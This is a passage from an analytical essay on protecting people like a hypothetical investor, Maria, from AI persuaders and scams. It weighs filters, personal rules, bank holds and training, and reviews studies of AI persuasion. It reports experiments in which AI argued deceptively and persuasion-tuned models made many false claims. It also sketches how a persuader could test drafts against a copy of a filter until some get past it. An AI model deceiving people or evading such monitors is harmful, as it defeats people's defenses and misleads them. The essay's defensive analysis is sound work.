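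With 80 percent coverage, 8 of every 100 attacks get past the filter in channels it covers, and 20 arrive through other channels. Maria falls for 11 of those 20. Her loss is 0.19 if she also falls for all 8 that get past the filter, and 0.11 if she catches them all. Both are far below 0.40, so this kind of dependence doesn't change the conclusion at 80 percent coverage. At 20 percent coverage, her loss is between 0.44 and 0.46, so the filter makes her worse off in either case.

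With the filter, she loses more if the channels it doesn't cover are also the ones where she judges worst. A live caller who can answer her doubts, for example, may well be harder to resist than an email. Suppose that without a filter she would fall for 70 percent of the telephone pitches that make up the uncovered fifth of attacks, and for 32.5 percent of everything else. Her average loss without the filter is still 0.40. With the filter, and the same 15-point fall in her judgment on both kinds of attack, her loss is 0.208 instead of the formula's 0.154.

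The model also leaves out honest messages that the filter wrongly removes, and it counts every successful attack as equally costly.

### One failure for everyone at once

An average loss also doesn't show how the failures are spread. For example, ten scam campaigns might each be sent to the same 100,000 people, who all use one filter. The filter covers every message and stops 90 percent of them, and people fall for 55 percent of the rest.

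If the filter's misses are spread evenly across the ten campaigns, each campaign gets 10,000 messages through and deceives 5,500 people. If the filter instead stops nine campaigns completely and misses every message in the tenth, that campaign deceives 55,000 people. The total is 55,000 in both cases, compared with 400,000 without a filter, so the filter prevents most of the harm. But in the second case, the tenth campaign deceives more people than the 40,000 it would have deceived without a filter.

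Concentrated harm can do more damage than the same harm spread out. A bank that can handle 5,500 fraud claims in a week may be unable to handle 55,000. A persuader who wants to swing an election or start a run on a bank needs many people to act at about the same time, and a shared blind spot makes that easier.

The misses of real filters fall somewhere between scattered and total. Filters built on the same language model are probably closer to total, because copies of a model tend to judge similar messages alike. The five models that Xu and colleagues tested differed widely, which suggests that spreading users across several good models would limit the damage from any one blind spot, though it would also leave some people with weaker models.

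How long a shared failure lasts depends on who notices it. Gmail's outage raised error rates, which set off an alarm. When a filter classes a type of manipulation as honest, it produces no error signal, so the filter's operator has to learn about the failure from users. In the phishing trial at a large company, staff reports exposed 252 real campaigns that had got past the company's filter. If a filter leads most people to stop looking, the first report will probably come later, after more people have lost money. Waiting periods elsewhere can make up for some of that delay. If Maria's bank held large transfers for two days, the first customers to complain about the Larkfield pitch could protect her and everyone else whose money hadn't yet moved.

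## Whether trained judgment can keep pace with superhuman persuaders

A bank's waiting period would protect Maria however persuasive the Larkfield pitch was. Her own judgment protects her only if it withstands the pitch, and the AI that writes it may be more persuasive than anyone she has met.

Here, a superhuman persuader means one that changes people's minds more than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions. It need not be able to talk anyone into anything, and it may persuade by giving good reasons. If an AI changed Maria's mind by showing her accurate figures on fees, she would be better off and would need no defense. Training therefore has to keep pace only with influence that works even when the persuader is wrong.

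### How persuasive AI is now

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. People rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation shifted their ratings 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message by the same model did. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original shift.

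Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders conflicted, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to make the human side as strong as possible. Their debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

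| Persuader | Shift toward the persuader's side, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. Of the people who began opposed to the AI's position, 48 percent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

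In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. That fading would not help Maria much, because she can transfer her savings in a few minutes.

By this evidence, AI is already a superhuman persuader in text conversations between strangers. The experiments did not cover phone calls, face-to-face meetings or persuaders people already trust, and the participants were paid volunteers. Opinions are also an imperfect guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the AI versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures.

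### Good reasons and false ones

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested honest and deceptive persuasion separately. They paid people for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some participants had a partner who argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them.

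| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct answers when the partner was honest | Correct answers when the partner was deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Claude therefore raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it was honest and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive. At those rates, someone who talks to it gains accuracy on average only if it is honest more than 55 percent of the time. Whether a more persuasive AI would help or harm Maria depends largely on who runs it and what they want from her.

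The AI in the 2026 experiments seems to have won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

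Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give a reason to be cautious about that explanation. In two experiments with 19,145 people, instructions to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Citing sources and numbers was also not associated with larger changes of opinion.

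Persuading people with many facts is rational persuasion if they weigh each fact. The 2026 data can't show whether people do that or just take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which a dishonest persuader could exploit. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take Maria more than an hour, while the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

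In the 2025 study, the most persuasive settings also tended to produce more errors. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because instructing a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive.

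### The argument that training must fall behind

The pessimistic argument is that AI persuaders improve within months, while people get better at resisting them slowly, if at all. People can't resist manipulation they don't recognize, and manipulation by better persuaders will be harder to recognize, so the training a person gets this year will soon fail against some of them.

The evidence that persuaders improve quickly is mixed. In the 2025 study, a model trained with ten times as much computing power moved people only about 1.6 points further. Changes made after a model's main training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn it picked the most promising of at least 12 drafts, which raised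 a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A scammer could use the same method without a large model.

Automated tests of newer models show no clear trend either. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, usually with a language model playing the person to be persuaded. The tests ranked the models very differently, with an average correlation of 0.25 among the eight reliable tests. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came first on two tests and last on another. More capable models generally did better at rational persuasion, but not on most of the manipulation tests. The manipulation results are less reassuring than they look, because capable models often refused the tasks and a refusal counted as a failure, whereas a scammer would choose a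 model that doesn't refuse or train the refusals away.

None of these experiments found a limit, but persuading people by making more claims probably has one. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of about 4 points, and the 2026 data fit a pattern in which multiplying the number of claims by the same factor adds about the same gain each time. Tripling the claims again would mean about 5,700 words per conversation, which takes most people more than 20 minutes to read. A persuader could still find a different method, and companies have released stronger models since the last of these conversations in May 2026.

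The premise that people improve slowly has better support. Forty-three of the elite debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. But they were learning to persuade, and learning to resist may be easier or harder. Training people to resist phishing barely lowered clicks in the hospital trial. Persuasion fell 11 points after Fan and colleagues' tutorial, but the chatbots were built on GPT-4o, an old model by now.

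The quiz takers learned faster, without any lesson. On the first question, Claude succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about 1 point per question, leaving about 4 points at the tenth. Nearly all of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers, so people became more discerning rather than ignoring Claude altogether. Liu and colleagues suggest that people discounted Claude's arguments after seeing that it was unreliable. After someone had stayed at least 80 percent sure of the correct answer while Claude argued against it, Claude succeeded 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise.

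This is encouraging, but the analysis was exploratory and the conditions favored the quiz takers. They often knew enough to catch Claude's errors, and Claude did not change its approach when people stopped believing it. Maria knows little about the Larkfield Fund, so she is less likely to catch the adviser's errors. Knowledge of the subject may help more than knowledge of persuasion tactics. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

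People can resist manipulation without recognizing it. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, dismissible warnings led people to follow less of the chatbot's steered advice without making them more aware of manipulation. Recognizing manipulative tactics may also not be enough to resist manipulation. In Akbulut and colleagues' investment task, a model instructed to use manipulative tactics got no more people to switch funds or invest a bonus than a model with the same hidden goal but no such instructions. Someone trained to spot the tactics could still follow the second model's advice.

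Even if all the premises held, training could still be worthwhile. A lesson that always prevented 5 bad decisions in 100 would prevent a shrinking share of the damage as persuaders improved, but it would still prevent those 5. Many of the persuaders Maria meets will also be less skilled than the best available.

### Rules that need no recognition

The best reply to the pessimistic argument is that Maria can decide how she will act before anyone starts persuading her. Suppose she writes down four rules for her savings. She can follow them without judging any message, so a more skillful message doesn't defeat them by being harder to see through.

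| Rule | What it does to the Larkfield pitch | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a day before moving money | The fund is still open in the morning, so she learns that the deadline was false | The pitch has no deadline and is just as convincing the next day |
| Call back on a number she already had | The fund's managers can tell her whether it is closing | The person who answers gains from the sale, as the platform's own staff would |
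| Ask someone who wasn't in the conversation | A friend may ask who earns a commission | The same chatbot has persuaded the friend too |
| Put no more than 10 percent of savings into one investment | She risks $4,000 instead of $40,000 | The persuader asks for $4,000 ten times, for ten different funds |

A day's delay helps Maria because it gives her time to check things and to find out whether a deadline is false. The persuasion itself would probably fade little overnight, since more than a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. She should spend the day checking, because rereading the adviser's messages might leave her more convinced.

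How she asks a friend matters for a similar reason. If she repeats the adviser's best arguments, her friend hears the same pitch from someone more trustworthy. If she asks only, "Would you put all your savings into one fund?", the friend can answer without hearing any of the adviser's claims.

With the rules in place, the persuader has to convince Maria that tonight is an exception. A superhuman persuader would presumably be good at that too, and could agree that her rules are wise, then argue that they were never meant for a case like this. She is safer if someone else enforces them. Besides holding large transfers for two days, her bank could wait a week before changing her limits. The persuader could still talk her into asking for a higher limit, but she would have a week to change her mind.

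Rules would also make Maria miss some honest offers that expire. She needs to act at once when a stranger is using her card, so her rules should delay payments but never delay freezing an account. Criminals exploit this urgency when they pose as a bank and tell people to move their savings to a "safe account." A rule against moving money on the day someone suggests it would guard against this scam and still let her respond to real fraud, because the bank can freeze an account without moving money out of it.

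The 2026 experiments suggest another rule that doesn't depend on recognition: slow the persuader down. Maria's software could show her at most 50 words every minute and a half, whoever writes them. At the measured rates, this would cut an AI's effect from about 14 points to about 10, making it roughly as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The limit would slow honest advisers just as much, and the experiment tested it only as a way to explain the AI's advantage.

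None of the persuasion experiments described here gave participants a rule to follow, so the case for such rules rests mainly on reasoning. A trial could have half the participants set a limit and a waiting period before they talk to a persuasive AI, then count how many of them ask for an exception.

Learning to use such rules is also a kind of training. It would teach Maria to notice when someone is asking for money, which is much easier than noticing when someone is manipulating her. Rules she sets herself are a boost in the same sense as her 24-hour hold on investment offers.

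### Influence over months

The rules work best against a single large request. A chatbot that Maria talks to every week could change what she wants without asking for much. It might praise people who take financial risks and mention the platform's funds in passing. By the time she decided to invest, she would happily wait a day and sincerely tell her friend that the decision was her own.

How much such influence could build up depends on how quickly each shift fades. Suppose each conversation moves Maria 10 points toward trusting the platform's funds, and 40 percent of any shift remains after a month. With one conversation a month, her total shift right after each conversation would level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With one a week, about 80 percent of the shift would remain at the next conversation, and the total would approach 50 points.

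These figures probably overstate the effect of frequent conversations, because the tenth conversation is unlikely to move her as far as the first. But the assumption of steady fading may make them too low. An effect that shrank by 60 percent a month would almost vanish after ten months, whereas the 2026 follow-up found about a seventh of the AI's original effect after 5 to 10 months. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future research. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers data that could help, from 770 Italian adults who talked with AI in four waves.

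Maria could adapt her rules to guard against gradual influence. A limit on her total investment would stop the adviser from taking all her savings $4,000 at a time. She could also write down now what the savings are for and how much she can afford to lose, and compare her plans with that note every six months. The comparison would show her whether she had changed her mind, but not whether her reasons were good. These rules would not protect her political opinions, because there is no transfer to delay or sum to limit.

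### Whether filters can keep pace

A filter has to recognize manipulation to stop it, so the pessimistic argument applies to filters too. But filters have an important advantage over Maria, since a developer can improve a filter for every user overnight and build it on the same models the persuaders use. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, weak wardens reduced the success of much stronger persuaders. Instructing the simulated users to be skeptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

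But the warden's notes were private, so the persuader could learn about them only from the user's replies. A real persuader might have a copy of the filter it faces and could test messages on it before sending them. Suppose the filter flags 90 percent of manipulative drafts, and the persuader writes 20 drafts of each message, discards those the filter flags, and sends the most persuasive of the rest. If the filter judged each draft independently, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Drafts by one model resemble each other, so the real chance would probably be lower, but the persuader can also write more than 20. Most of this method already exists, since a model in the 2025 study chose the most persuasive of 12 to 20 drafts.

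The drafts that get through the filter may be milder, but how much that protects Maria is uncertain, since Akbulut and colleagues found that more frequent manipulative cues did not consistently lead to more success. Developers could also keep the filter on their own servers so that nobody can practice against a copy. That conflicts with running a warden on the user's device for privacy, because persuaders could more easily get a copy there.

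Software may keep up better than people at checking facts. In the 2025 study, an automated fact-checker's ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers, and software can check dozens of claims while Maria reads them. It would catch the Larkfield Fund's false deadline if the closing date were public. But about 70 percent of the most persuasive AI's claims would be accurate and pass the check. A persuader could also stick to true claims and leave out the commission.

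It is therefore still unclear whether weak assistants can keep protecting people against stronger persuaders. An experiment could let the persuader practice against the warden, then have the developers update the warden, and repeat this over many rounds with new users each time. If the persuader's success rate settled well below its rate without a warden, weak wardens could be a lasting defense. If it climbed back after every update, each update would protect users only temporarily.

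## Who is protected and who is left out

Even a defense that keeps up with the persuaders protects only the people who can use it. Maria reads well, owns a smartphone and has a bank that might delay a large transfer. The same assistant may do much less for someone who has early dementia, uses a basic phone, or speaks a language that software handles badly.

| Design | What it asks of the user | Who is likely to go without |
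|---|---|---|
| Prebunking or a course | Time, motivation, literacy, and memory that lasts until the next pitch | People who are busy, read with difficulty or forget the lesson |
| Socratic assistant | Patience and some background knowledge in the middle of a conversation | People who are tired or know little about the subject |
| Adviser | Reading a warning and believing it over a persuader they may like | People who dismiss warnings or can't follow them |
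| Filter | A suitable device, a supported language, sometimes a fee, and enough trust to let software read private messages | People who use other devices or channels, or distrust the provider |
| Bank delay or trusted contact | An account that offers it and, for the contact, someone honest to name | People with no such account or nobody close |

### Lessons that help some people more than others

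Herzog and Hertwig see a serious risk that boosts will widen inequality, because disadvantaged people may lack the time or motivation that a boost requires. The size of the risk depends on how much the boost demands. One of their undemanding examples is the Dutch Reach, in which drivers open the car door with the hand farther from it, so that they turn and see any cyclist coming up behind.

Herzog and Hertwig recommend making boosts simple, explaining them accessibly, and combining them with regulation and other policies. Self-nudges can also help, because people arrange their surroundings so that the choices they want take less effort. Herzog and Hertwig cite a study by Schunk and colleagues in which a short school course in self-regulation narrowed the gap in later enrollment between richer and poorer children. Teaching such a course in school also reaches children who would never have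 volunteered for it.

Nudges have a similar problem, because they preserve freedom only for people able and motivated to reverse them. Herzog and Hertwig worry that less educated or poorer people will more often accept whatever the designer chose. A filter with a button that shows the original message could fail in the same way if only confident users press it.

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, measured who benefits from a lesson on investment fraud. They tested 1,976 American adults from a representative panel, which gives a tablet and internet access to members who have none. One group watched a three-minute video about five common fraud techniques. Two of these, false urgency and the claim that people like you have already joined, appear in the Larkfield pitch. Another group read the same material, and the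 rest got no lesson. Everyone then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to invest in two fraudulent offers and a legitimate one.

| Lesson | Fraudulent offers | Legitimate offer | Discernment (legitimate minus fraudulent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 5.14 | −0.27 |
| Text | 3.03 | 4.51 | 1.48 |
| Video | 3.21 | 4.80 | 1.59 |

Without a lesson, people found the fraudulent offers slightly more attractive than the honest one. Both lessons reversed this, but they also made people a little more cautious about the honest offer.

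Six months later, people who had received a single lesson judged the fraudulent offers no better than people who had received none. Half of the people given a lesson had also received a reminder after three months, in the format they hadn't yet seen. Those who got the reminder were still less willing to invest in the fraudulent offers, and no less willing to invest in the honest ones.

But the text and the reminder helped people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy more, so the remedy for forgetting also favored people who already had an advantage. Among people who scored lower on these measures, those who had only read the text thought losses on the fraudulent offers were less likely than those who had no lesson, so the text alone may have left them worse off. The video alone showed no such gap between higher and lower scorers, but its average effect had also disappeared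 by then.

### AI help with messaging scams

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* tested help that arrives during the scam. Its 78 participants judged eight short text conversations, four of them scams. With each conversation, 42 of the participants also saw a scam score and a prediction of what a scammer would write next. Of the participants with this help, 95 percent recognized the only job scam, compared with 64 percent of those without it.

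The paper describes this gain as 23 to 31 percent, but the figures are percentage points. The 31 is the raw difference, and the lower estimates adjust for age and other characteristics. With so few participants, an adjusted gain of 23 points is compatible with a true gain of about 3 to 43 points. On the other three scams, 94 to 97 percent of the unaided group answered correctly, so help could add little.

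The researchers also set the scores and predictions by hand so that they were always right, so the result shows what a perfect assistant might add. In a second test, the same people saw a language model's own explanations of its verdicts and did no better than the unaided group.

Participants under 25 did about 22 points worse on the job scam than those aged 25 to 44, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The paper also reports a "paradox" that young people, who needed the help most, were the least likely to find it useful, but the standard errors in its tables imply that only one person in the group with help was under 25. The accuracy result is more plausible because young people have less experience of how employers recruit, but it comes from one test conversation.

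### Older people's losses and what training achieves

Older people lose a lot of money to fraud, but it is less clear that they fall for it more often. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $2.4 billion in 2024, four times as much as in 2020, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects these reports, estimates that true losses could be as high as $81.5 billion. Yet in its 2018 data, summarized in Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Says Protecting Older Americans is One of Its "Top Priorities"*, older adults were the least likely to report losing money, and lost more when they did. Older victims are less likely to report a scam, so complaints are an imperfect guide. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) finds no consensus on whether older people are more susceptible.

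Cognitive ability may matter more than age. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* linked lower ability to more victimization even among people who were aging normally. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers posing as a fictitious government agency contacted 644 people, aged 86 on average, about a possible breach of a retirement account. Of these, 68.5 percent did not engage, and 15.1 percent engaged but withheld personal information. The other 16.4 percent engaged without skepticism, and nearly three-quarters of them gave personal information. Vulnerability was related to cognition, financial literacy and awareness of scams.

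Some training does change what older people do. DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*, randomly assigned older victims of mail fraud to get one letter from the postal inspection service, that letter plus five more mailings two weeks apart, or nothing. The letter told them they had paid a scammer and explained how to spot mail scams. Over four months, the single letter reduced repeat victimization by 8.6 percent and the series by 22.4 percent.

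This is unusually good evidence, because the inspectors counted real payments they had intercepted in the mail. But the count would miss someone who stopped mailing checks and paid a telephone scammer instead. The mailings also continued for much of the four months, so the trial can't show how long the benefit lasts after they stop.

In *Ability to Detect Digital Risks*, Ferreira, Karnikowski and colleagues (2025) studied 101 Brazilians aged 60 and over, some of whom took a 32-hour course on digital safety. The course improved their recognition of misinformation, but not their scores on financial fraud or digital security. People at risk of dementia did worse than others before and after the course. According to the review *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging*, research has largely ignored the long-term effects of training on older people.

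### Delays, trusted contacts and blocked calls

Other safeguards require much less of the person at risk. In the United States, rules from FINRA, which regulates brokers, let firms delay a payment they suspect is part of financial exploitation. According to Rininger (2023), a hold can last up to 15 days, or longer if a regulator or court extends it. Firms must also invite customers over 65 to name a trusted contact, whom the firm can call if it suspects abuse.

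A hold on a payment can protect even a customer who won't listen to warnings. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* mentions cases in which bank employees failed to talk customers out of paying probable fraudsters.

Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, compared places that had adopted state laws letting financial staff hold suspicious payments with places that had not yet done so. Abuse fell in both the reports that financial professionals file with the US Treasury and FBI crime data. The FBI data matter because staff who can stop a payment themselves might file fewer reports even if abuse has not fallen. The laws had more effect on high-value crimes and in places where older people were isolated.

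*Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) estimates that suspected cases of elder financial abuse fell by 4 to 6 percent. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* reports a 15 percent cut in abuse. An earlier version of the paper estimates 0.6 fewer cases per county per month by the fourth year, but that is 15 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of cases varies, rather than 15 percent of the cases.

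National Trading Standards' *Scam and nuisance phone calls return to pre-COVID-19 levels* describes a British scheme that installed 1,084 call blockers on landlines. The average user was 75. Over six months, the devices stopped 98,701 scam and nuisance calls, more than 99 percent of those received. The blockers ask unknown callers to identify themselves, which some honest callers may not bother to do, and they can't stop calls to mobile phones.

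Rosenorn-Lanng and Corbin-Clarke (2020), in *Exploring the Impact of Call Blockers on User Well-Being*, surveyed 181 users before their call blockers were installed and three months afterward. Their average well-being rose from below the national average to about level with it. But the study had no comparison group, and people who apply for a blocker when they are getting many nuisance calls might have felt better later anyway.

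Stricter settings can also block legitimate callers. Nation.Cymru reports that scam callers got past the ordinary filter on an 85-year-old Welsh woman's device. Officials then set it to accept only callers on a trusted list. Her niece was delighted, but that setting would also block a hospital calling from a number not on the list.

### Children and speakers of less supported languages

There is little evidence on these groups. Schunk and colleagues found that children can benefit from a boost, but the school course they tested taught self-regulation, not resistance to manipulation. The experiments on wardens and other live assistants did not test whether these assistants protect children.

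A filter that reads a language badly may miss manipulation and flag honest messages. Commercial models flagged many honest conversations in Kim and colleagues' Korean study, but the researchers did not run the same test in English, so the cause may have been the unfamiliar type of call rather than the language. An AI persuader may write poorly in a language with little training data, but human scammers who speak it well would not have that problem.

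### Whether filters help vulnerable people most

People who catch little manipulation by themselves have the most to gain from a filter, provided it covers the channels that reach them. The formula for Maria's losses shows how much coverage matters. Suppose again that the filter stops 90 percent of the attacks it covers and lowers a person's own catch rate by 15 percentage points.

| Person | Share caught alone | Attacks the filter covers | Loss without filter | Loss with filter |
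|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, well covered | 60% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.154 |
| Vulnerable, well covered | 30% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.238 |
| Vulnerable, poorly covered | 30% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.621 |

With equal coverage, the filter prevents 46 of every 100 attacks from succeeding against the vulnerable person, compared with 25 for the skilled one. With poor coverage, it prevents only 8.

Field evidence generally suggests that filtering helps isolated or vulnerable people most. The laws that allowed payment holds helped isolated people most, and in the call-blocker survey, well-being rose most among people who lived alone or considered themselves vulnerable. The survey is weaker evidence because these groups started with lower scores and had more room to improve.

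Vulnerable people may not get equal coverage. A free call blocker is no use to someone who has only a mobile phone, and the most isolated customers may have nobody to name as a trusted contact. If a customer names a relative who is already taking their money, the safeguard could alert that relative.

### Whether filtering only the vulnerable is disrespectful

The objection to singling people out is that it treats them as incapable because of a group they belong to. This objection is strong when the filter is compulsory and the group is defined by age. In the government impersonation experiment, the participants were 86 on average, and about 88 percent of them kept their personal information to themselves without help. A compulsory filter for everyone their age would restrict this majority to protect the remaining minority, and it would do nothing for a 22-year-old who believes a fake recruiter.

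Some financial industry organizations that support stronger protections similarly told FINRA that "any sound policy should apply to consumers of all ages," according to Financial Planning's *Highly confident investors struggle to detect fraud, FINRA finds*.

The objection is much weaker when people choose the filter. Age UK's *trueCall call blocker service* describes a local scheme that gives free devices to people who meet at least one condition, such as having memory problems, living alone or having been defrauded. This directs limited money to people at higher risk without forcing a device on anyone. In the scheme that Rosenorn-Lanng and Corbin-Clarke studied, applicants consented and the device offered three levels of restriction. About half of the applicants did not consider themselves vulnerable, so wanting a filter does not have to mean admitting incapacity.

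A public scheme could therefore offer the same filter to everyone and spend its money on devices and installation for those who can't manage alone. Payment holds can also avoid the insult if a suspicious payment triggers them rather than the customer's age.

Consent is hardest to get from people with dementia, who may need the filter most when they are least able to decide about it. They could choose a trusted contact and a call setting while still well, as Maria sets her rules before a persuader reaches her. That would not settle whether their family should turn the filter off if they later ask, which is a question about paternalism as well as fraud.

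## Which design better preserves epistemic autonomy

When a person with dementia asks their family to turn a filter off, the family has to weigh the person's safety against their epistemic autonomy, which is control over how one forms one's beliefs, including when one relies on others. Critics and defenders of filters both claim to protect epistemic autonomy, partly because the term covers three different things.

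### Three kinds of control

Self-reliance means thinking for oneself. Maria is self-reliant about the Larkfield Fund if she weighs the evidence and reaches her own opinion.

Self-government means deciding when to rely on others. Maria can govern herself while knowing little about funds, if she has good reasons for choosing an adviser, limits what she trusts the adviser with, and leaves if the advice turns out badly.

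Non-domination means not being at another's mercy. Maria lacks it if someone could change what she believes whenever they liked, without her noticing or being able to stop them, even if they never do. Philip Pettit and other republican political philosophers make the same point about freedom in general when they argue that a servant with a kind master is still not free.

Being self-reliant is different from governing oneself. If the investment platform picks every article Maria reads, she may weigh each one carefully and still be under the platform's control. If she follows a sister whose advice has been good for twenty years, she isn't being self-reliant, but she is governing herself and can ask someone else tomorrow.

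### Deferring to others and staying in charge

Some philosophers deny that autonomy requires self-reliance. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that we have to trust our own faculties because we can't check our memory or perception without using them. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency commits us to trusting them to some degree. When someone is more likely than we are to be right about a subject, we should let their belief replace our own reasons on that subject, rather than add it to them. She calls this preemption. It is compatible with autonomy because the person who defers has first judged, conscientiously, that deferring will work better than figuring the matter out alone. She accepts that a navigation system can be an authority in this sense, so a defensive assistant could be one too.

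The argument for replacing one's own reasons with an assistant's judgment is that it can make a person right more often. Suppose an assistant judges 90 percent of messages correctly, Maria judges 70 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 messages in every 100, and the assistant will be right on 27 of those. If Maria always follows it, she is right 90 percent of the time. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, picked at random, she is right 80 percent of the time. Overruling helps only if she can identify the disagreements where she is likely to be right.

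The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that people can also suspend judgment, which is second best but avoids error. Zagzebski replies that an authority can recommend suspending judgment too, though she allows that someone who cares more about avoiding falsehood than about gaining truth may reasonably suspend judgment more often. Maria is in that position with the Larkfield Fund, because she loses little by leaving her money where it is for another day.

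Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that preemption is riskier when the authority is an AI. A good record can make a system look infallible, its users often can't reconstruct its reasoning, and a system that selects what people see can shape their beliefs without their noticing. Lange would have people treat its output as a strong reason alongside their own. By default they would still follow a reliable system, but they would hold back in four situations:

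- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- The system shows bias or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably did not consider.

Because of the default, this advice is closer to Zagzebski's than the labels suggest, but the exceptions matter more here. Maria can watch for all four exceptions when a warden comments on messages she can read. If a filter silently blocks the messages, she can't count its mistakes, ask a friend about a message or notice that she knew better. Lange expects few current systems to meet the conditions for justified deference, which include a way for users to detect when something has gone wrong.

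People also want more from their beliefs than accuracy. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book on the subject, Baril objects that reaching one's own understanding of important matters, especially moral and religious ones, may be part of living well. If so, some people have reason to work out such beliefs for themselves even when an authority is available. The objection is weaker for questions about fund fees than for questions about how Maria should vote.

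### The argument that filters reduce autonomy

The case against filters has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's beliefs are autonomous only if they answer to reasons that the person can assess.
2. A filter determines which reasons reach the person.
3. People cannot assess reasons that never reach them.
4. So a filter reduces its user's autonomy.

One objection is that this argument would also count against newspapers, since an editor who rejects a hundred articles also determines which reasons reach readers. Marchal and colleagues note that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. If the first premise means that people must assess all the evidence themselves, hardly anyone is autonomous about anything. If it also counts reasons for trusting a source, a reader with good evidence that the editor is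 trustworthy meets the requirement.

The comparison with editors is limited because a newspaper's readers can buy a rival paper to see what the first one left out, whereas Maria has no other version to check when a single filter covers her mail, chat and calls.

The other objection is that Maria can choose a filter. She may prefer not to spend her evenings weighing sales pitches, and refusing to hear them is a way of controlling how she forms beliefs. But to govern herself, she must also be able to revise that choice. A silent filter hides the honest messages it wrongly blocks, so it can seem to make fewer mistakes than it does.

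The argument against filtering holds in a narrower form. Any filter makes its user less self-reliant in judging the messages it blocks. It reduces the user's self-government only if they didn't choose it or can't find out what it does, and it creates domination if its provider can change the rules without the user noticing.

### Filtering without asking

Many filters are on by default, without the user's consent. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that interfering with someone's inquiry without their consent is sometimes justified when it helps them know more or believe fewer falsehoods. People tend to overrate their own reasoning, so more freedom to inquire as they please can leave them worse informed.

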